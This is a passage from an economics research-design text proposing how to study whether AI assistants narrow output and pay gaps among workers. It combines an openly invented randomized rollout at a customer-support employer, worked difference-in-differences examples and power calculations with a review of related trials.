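None of the pay studies above recorded what each worker produced, and the experiments on output did not track workers' salaries. A complete study would measure both. It would need a randomized rollout at one large employer, to test whether AI narrows differences in output, and a national study of pay and hiring, to detect effects that one employer's records cannot show. The employer described here and all its figures are invented.

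### A rollout in random order

The employer has 120 customer-support teams of ten agents. Every agent answers written tickets and takes phone calls. The employer has bought an AI assistant that drafts replies to tickets but does not help with calls, so tickets are the more exposed task. After a year of baseline records, the teams get the assistant in random order over six quarters.

Because of the random draw, early and late teams differ only by chance, so parallel trends hold on average for any measure of spread.

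Everyone on a team gets the assistant at the same time because agents copy each other's replies and share tips. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment that instead assigned access individually to half of 7,137 workers at many firms. The median worker had only one close coworker with the tool. Results from such a trial may not apply to teams where everyone has the tool.

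Assigning teams leaves 120 units to compare instead of 1,200, which makes the estimates less precise. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (Xiong, Athey and colleagues, 2019) shows how to recover some of that precision. If an experiment has T periods and the treatment affects only the current period, the best share of units to have under treatment in period t is (2t − 1)/(2T). Over six quarters, that means 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 110 of the 120 teams. If effects carry over into later periods, as they would while agents are learning, the best shares no longer rise by the same amount each period.

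Xiong and colleagues also show that a study should treat the same share of each kind of unit in any given period. The company therefore sorts its teams into ten groups of 12, by past output and share of beginners. In each group, one team starts in the first quarter, two start in each of the next five, and one waits until the study is over. Castro (2026), in *Generative AI and Productivity in the Global South*, registered a simpler version at a bank in Uganda. That study puts 80 branches into 40 matched pairs and gives one branch in each pair an AI tool for loan officers.

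Some agents on the waiting teams will already be using AI. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard found that among Danish workers in exposed occupations whose employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided tools or training, about 40% had used a chatbot at work and about 7% used one daily. The rollout therefore measures what the company's assistant adds to the AI tools agents already use, and researchers need to survey agents about their own AI use before the draw and in every quarter.

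### Grading the work

Output is the number of acceptable tickets or calls an agent completes per eight hours spent on that task. If an agent closes 50 tickets in eight hours and 80% are acceptable, the agent's output is 40. Unlike a five-point grade, this measure has a true zero.

Raters decide which tickets and calls are acceptable by reading replies and call transcripts in shuffled order, without names or dates. They also guess which replies AI helped to write. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the grading is not really blind, and researchers should check whether raters judged suspected AI replies differently.

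The raters grade 20 tickets and 20 calls per agent in the last quarter before the rollout, and again in the fourth quarter of the rollout. By then 50 teams have had the assistant for at least three months, 20 are just starting and 50 are still waiting. Grading all 1,200 agents twice comes to 96,000 items, or 8,000 hours of work at five minutes each.

The graded tickets also need to be comparable across agents. Ni and colleagues note that Alibaba's system used agents' past performance when matching them with customers, so strong and weak agents may have faced different problems. To avoid this, the invented employer sends a random tenth of its tickets to whichever agent is free, and the raters grade only those.

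Grading small samples can create a false narrowing. If 75% of an agent's tickets are acceptable, random error in a graded sample of 20 adds about 0.017 to the log variance. If the assistant raises every agent's rate to 90%, random error adds only 0.006. The measured variance falls by 0.011 although the gaps between agents have not changed. Researchers can avoid this by applying the covariance method, used earlier for daily variation, to each agent's odd and even weeks.

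### The plan to register in advance

| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Main outcome | Log variance of ticket output among agents in the same team |
| Main comparison | Change from baseline to the fourth quarter in the 50 teams with the assistant, minus the change in the 50 waiting teams |
| Sample | Agents employed on the day of the draw and still employed in the fourth quarter, counted in their original teams |
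| Agents who leave | A range of estimates based on stated assumptions about how they would have performed |
| Statistical test | Redraw the rollout order 10,000 times within the groups of 12, and count how often chance gives an estimate as large |
| Other outcomes | Average output, the coefficient of variation (CV), Lorenz curves, call output, pay, hires and departures |

The variance of log output or log pay works well as the main outcome because researchers can split it into luck and lasting differences between workers. The coefficient of variation is still useful for testing Chen and Meng's additive model.

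Registration matters most for choices that researchers could otherwise make after seeing the results. Cruces and colleagues, for example, registered that they would divide education groups at completion of half a postsecondary degree. In this study, the researchers register which agents count, which quarter to use and how to treat people who leave. They keep every agent in the main sample, whether or not the agent uses the assistant, because dropping non-users would undo the randomization.

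Calls are a secondary outcome because the assistant may affect them indirectly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found such an effect in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, an experiment with 647 Alibaba support workers in August 2024. An AI system handled some standard chats under the workers' supervision, and the workers handled all other chats themselves. Customer ratings fell by 0.412 points for the chats eligible for AI. The other chats were rated 0.091 points higher and became 1.8% shorter, apparently because workers could give them more attention. A researcher who used those other chats as the comparison would have estimated a fall of 0.503 points, about a fifth too large.

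### An invented dataset

The table shows output for two invented teams. The early team has the assistant in the second period and the late team does not. Agent P leaves the early team, and the company replaces P with T, who is more experienced. To keep the arithmetic simple, the figures are long-run averages without luck or grading error.

| Team | Agent | Tickets before | Tickets after | Calls before | Calls after |
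|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | P | 20 | left | 12 | left |
| Early | Q | 30 | 36 | 15 | 16 |
| Early | R | 40 | 44 | 20 | 20 |
| Early | S | 60 | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Early | T | not yet hired | 45 | not yet hired | 19 |
| Late | U | 24 | 26 | 12 | 12 |
| Late | V | 30 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Late | W | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Late | X | 50 | 50 | 24 | 24 |

The log variances, dividing by one less than the number of agents, are:

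| Agents included | Task | Team | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone employed | Tickets | Early | 0.215 | 0.044 | −0.171 |
| | Tickets | Late | 0.104 | 0.080 | −0.024 |
| | Calls | Early | 0.094 | 0.028 | −0.066 |
| | Calls | Late | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.000 |
| Present throughout | Tickets | Early | 0.121 | 0.066 | −0.055 |
| | Calls | Early | 0.056 | 0.041 | −0.015 |

Nobody joined or left the late team, so its figures are the same in both versions. For everyone employed, the difference-in-differences (DiD) estimate for tickets is:

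−0.171 − (−0.024) = −0.147

For agents present throughout, it is:

−0.055 − (−0.024) = −0.031

Almost four-fifths of the apparent narrowing came from replacing P with T. Subtracting the change in calls as well gives −0.081 for everyone and −0.016 for agents present throughout. These smaller figures are better estimates if something other than the assistant affected both tasks in the early team, but worse if the assistant changed how agents handled calls.

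The estimate for agents present throughout also has a weakness, because it excludes P, the weakest agent, who may have had the most to gain. Had P stayed, the estimate for the original four agents would have been −0.103 if P had reached 30 tickets with the assistant, and +0.023, a slight widening, if P had still completed only 20. The registered range for leavers shows this uncertainty. The range is narrow when few agents leave, so the researchers should also report how many left the early and late teams.

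### How large a change in output could the employer detect?

If log output follows a bell curve, the estimated variance in a team of ten has a standard error of √(2/9), or 47% of its true value. Averaging over 50 teams reduces this to 6.7%, and the difference between two sets of 50 teams has a standard error of 9.4%. An effect must be about 2.8 standard errors for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, so the study could detect a fall of about 26% in the variance, or 14% in the standard deviation.

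This calculation ignores the baseline data, which can improve precision. It also ignores grading error, extreme values and differences in the effect between teams, which all reduce precision. Even so, a 35% fall in the standard deviation would be easy to detect, because it means a 58% fall in the variance.

Low take-up is a bigger threat to the study than having too few teams. Suppose the CV of output starts at 0.35, and the assistant adds the same amount to the output of each agent who uses it, enough to cut the CV by 35% if everyone used it. If a random half of the agents in each team use it, the CV falls only to 0.348, for the same reason as in the earlier example of partial use. The company therefore needs to train agents and encourage them to use the assistant. In the Danish survey, among workers whose employers encouraged use, provided their own chatbot and offered training, 93% had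 used chatbots at work but only 28% used one daily.

### Why pay needs far more data

A rough calculation shows how small the effect on pay could be. Suppose AI reduces the spread of output by 35% on the tasks it helps with, those tasks make up half the job, half of workers use AI, and a fifth of the change in output differences reaches pay:

0.35 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.0175

The spread of pay then falls by about 1.75%. This calculation assumes that the four numbers multiply, that AI has no effect on other tasks, and that log gaps in output and pay start out the same size. It also assumes that halving adoption halves the effect, which is reasonable if half of employers adopt AI for all their staff and researchers measure the spread within each employer, but far too optimistic if users and non-users work side by side. The pass-through of 0.20 is borrowed from Chen and Meng's figure for how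 pay responds to a firm's profits, which is a different relationship.

In Chen and Meng's final regression, with occupation groups and 635 occupations, the standard error was 0.0083. The smallest effect it could detect with 80% power is:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.0083 = 0.023 per unit of exposure

For an occupation with a 90/10 pay ratio of 2.33, the log ratio is about 0.85, so a 1.75% change in it is 0.0148. If exposed and comparison occupations differ by one unit of exposure, the regression would detect an effect of this size 43% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,560 equally informative occupations, but the official US list has fewer than 900.

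In practice the power was much lower, because only about 17% of the 2023 pay data came from after ChatGPT's release. That would shrink the visible effect to 0.0025 and the chance of detecting it to about 6%, compared with a 5% chance of a significant result if there were no effect.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the standard error at 0.0083, as if all the later data dated from after AI arrived.

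| Changed assumption | Fall in pay spread | Fall in log 90/10 ratio | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75% | 0.0148 | 43% |
| Output spread falls by 7%, not 35% | 0.35% | 0.0030 | 6% |
| AI use is 29%, not 50% | 1.0% | 0.0085 | 18% |
| Everyone uses AI | 3.5% | 0.0296 | 95% |
| Pass-through is 0.07 | 0.6% | 0.0052 | 10% |
| Pass-through is 0.25 | 2.2% | 0.0185 | 61% |
| Pass-through is 1, as with piece rates | 8.75% | 0.0740 | Over 99% |

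The lower figures in the second and third rows have precedents. The CV fell by 7% on one of the tasks in the UK experiment with ChatGPT. Alibaba's agents used their assistant in an average of 29% of chats when they had access. Ni and colleagues estimated that using it raised ratings by 0.184 points, more than four times the 0.042-point effect of access.

Data from the single employer could not show whether AI narrows pay differences either. If the correlation between agents' log pay in one year and the next is 0.95, a study with 500 agents in each comparison group could detect a fall of about 6% or more in the standard deviation of log pay. The expected fall is only 3.5% even if everyone uses the assistant, and detecting that would take about 1,250 agents in each group.

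Timing is also a problem. If the rollout starts in January and the company sets salaries each January, only one pay round takes place while some teams have the assistant and others are waiting, and by then only the first ten teams have used it for a full year. The company is unlikely to make the others wait several more years for a study.

A company that pays by the piece would be a better place to study earnings. The Alibaba workers in Wang and colleagues' experiment earned an amount per chat, multiplied by a quality bonus for the chats that AI could not handle. Changes in their output could therefore affect their pay within weeks, but the results would not apply to salaried staff.

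### The national study

As Lichtinger points out, a trial that gives workers a tool cannot reveal a firm's decision to cut a position or not to open one. It also cannot show how pay changes when other employers change their offers. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that firms willing to run randomized rollouts tend to be large and well-resourced, while most employees work in smaller workplaces.

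The second part of the study would therefore use a national register like Denmark's. Researchers would calculate the log variance of hourly pay for each occupation in each workplace every year, starting at least five years before ChatGPT's release. They would also record hires, departures and the experience of new staff.

Researchers would need a separate source of data on AI adoption. Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 workers to their 2024 survey and received 25,000 responses, about 22%. At that rate, getting 20 responses from one workplace would mean inviting about 90 people. Fewer may be enough, though, because the survey only has to establish whether the workplace uses AI. The register can supply pay data for everyone, including people who did not respond.

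A complete study would need to compare workplaces that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, and occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones. The first comparison misses changes in pay that affect everyone in an occupation. The second captures those changes, but it also picks up the effects of interest rates, remote work and other shocks.

Comparing occupations can give a different result from comparing workplaces, as it did in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment had declined in exposed occupations, as in the US. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost young workers at much the same rates as other workplaces, so the firms that adopted chatbots didn't cause the decline. It could come from market-wide effects of AI or from something else.

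With millions of jobs, sampling error would be small. Detecting a 1.75% fall in the standard deviation would take roughly 50,000 workers in each of the four cells of a difference-in-differences design, if their pay were independent. Drift between occupations is a harder problem, because the expected effect of AI is about the same size as the four-year drift in the US and OECD data from before chatbots were widely used. A national estimate would be convincing only if the narrowing began after adoption, appeared in workplaces that adopted at different times, and was clearly larger than earlier drift.

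### What each result would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Output narrows among the original agents, but pay does not | Weaker agents caught up, and pay has not followed or has changed too little to detect |
| Output or pay narrows among everyone employed, but not among the original staff | The employer changed whom it hired or kept |
| Output narrows because the best agents get worse | The assistant disrupts strong agents' work |
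| Output narrows equally on tickets and calls | Agents moved attention between tasks, or something else changed in the teams |
| Raters see a narrowing, but customers of weak agents return just as often | AI improved the writing without solving more problems |
| Output does not narrow, and few agents use the assistant | The trial says little about what wider use would do |
| Output widens, and most agents use the assistant | Stronger agents gain more from AI |
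| Pay narrows within workplaces but widens across the occupation | Some employers' pay has pulled ahead, perhaps because of higher profits |
| Pay narrows in exposed occupations, equally with and without AI at the workplace | The market changed for everyone in those occupations, because of AI or another shock |

More than one of these can be true at once. Weak agents may catch up while the company stops hiring beginners, so the researchers report each estimate both for everyone and for the original staff.

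### Trials that come close

The Nuffield Foundation's *AI, performance, and wellbeing* describes the nearest match in scale. Researchers at Oxford plan to give 38,000 office employees in 96 countries access to an AI chatbot in randomly assigned, staggered groups over 18 months, and to collect records of pay, promotions and departures. But the chatbot coaches employees on projects, relationships and stress and does not draft their work. The trial also randomizes access by individual, so colleagues with and without access will work together.

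Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, study a kind of work closer to what a complete study would cover. A large technology firm randomly gave sales and support staff a set of AI tools, including one that listens to calls and suggests what to say. Bloom and Moore will examine whether gains come from workers learning or from less productive workers leaving, like Q's improvement and P's departure in the invented team. They registered the study in May 2026, after the main experimental period of 2024–2025 and after the firm had analyzed some of the sales outcomes, so the registration gives less protection against choosing an analysis after seeing results.

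Other rollouts vary how much people use AI rather than who has it. *When Less Is More* (2026) examines a firm that cut its target for employees' use of an AI assistant from 200 queries to 100, at different times across 42 branches. Local personnel teams set the dates, so the order was not random, although the branches' earlier characteristics did not predict it. *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption* is a registered trial that randomly assigns incentives to engineering teams at a manufacturer that is introducing an AI assistant. Both approaches could help with low take-up.

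Neither Bloom and Moore nor Castro registered the spread of output as an outcome. Both trials will have records of individual performance with and without AI, so measuring the spread would require little new data. Bloom and Moore would have to ask the firm for this measure, because the firm runs the analysis itself and gives them only aggregate results.
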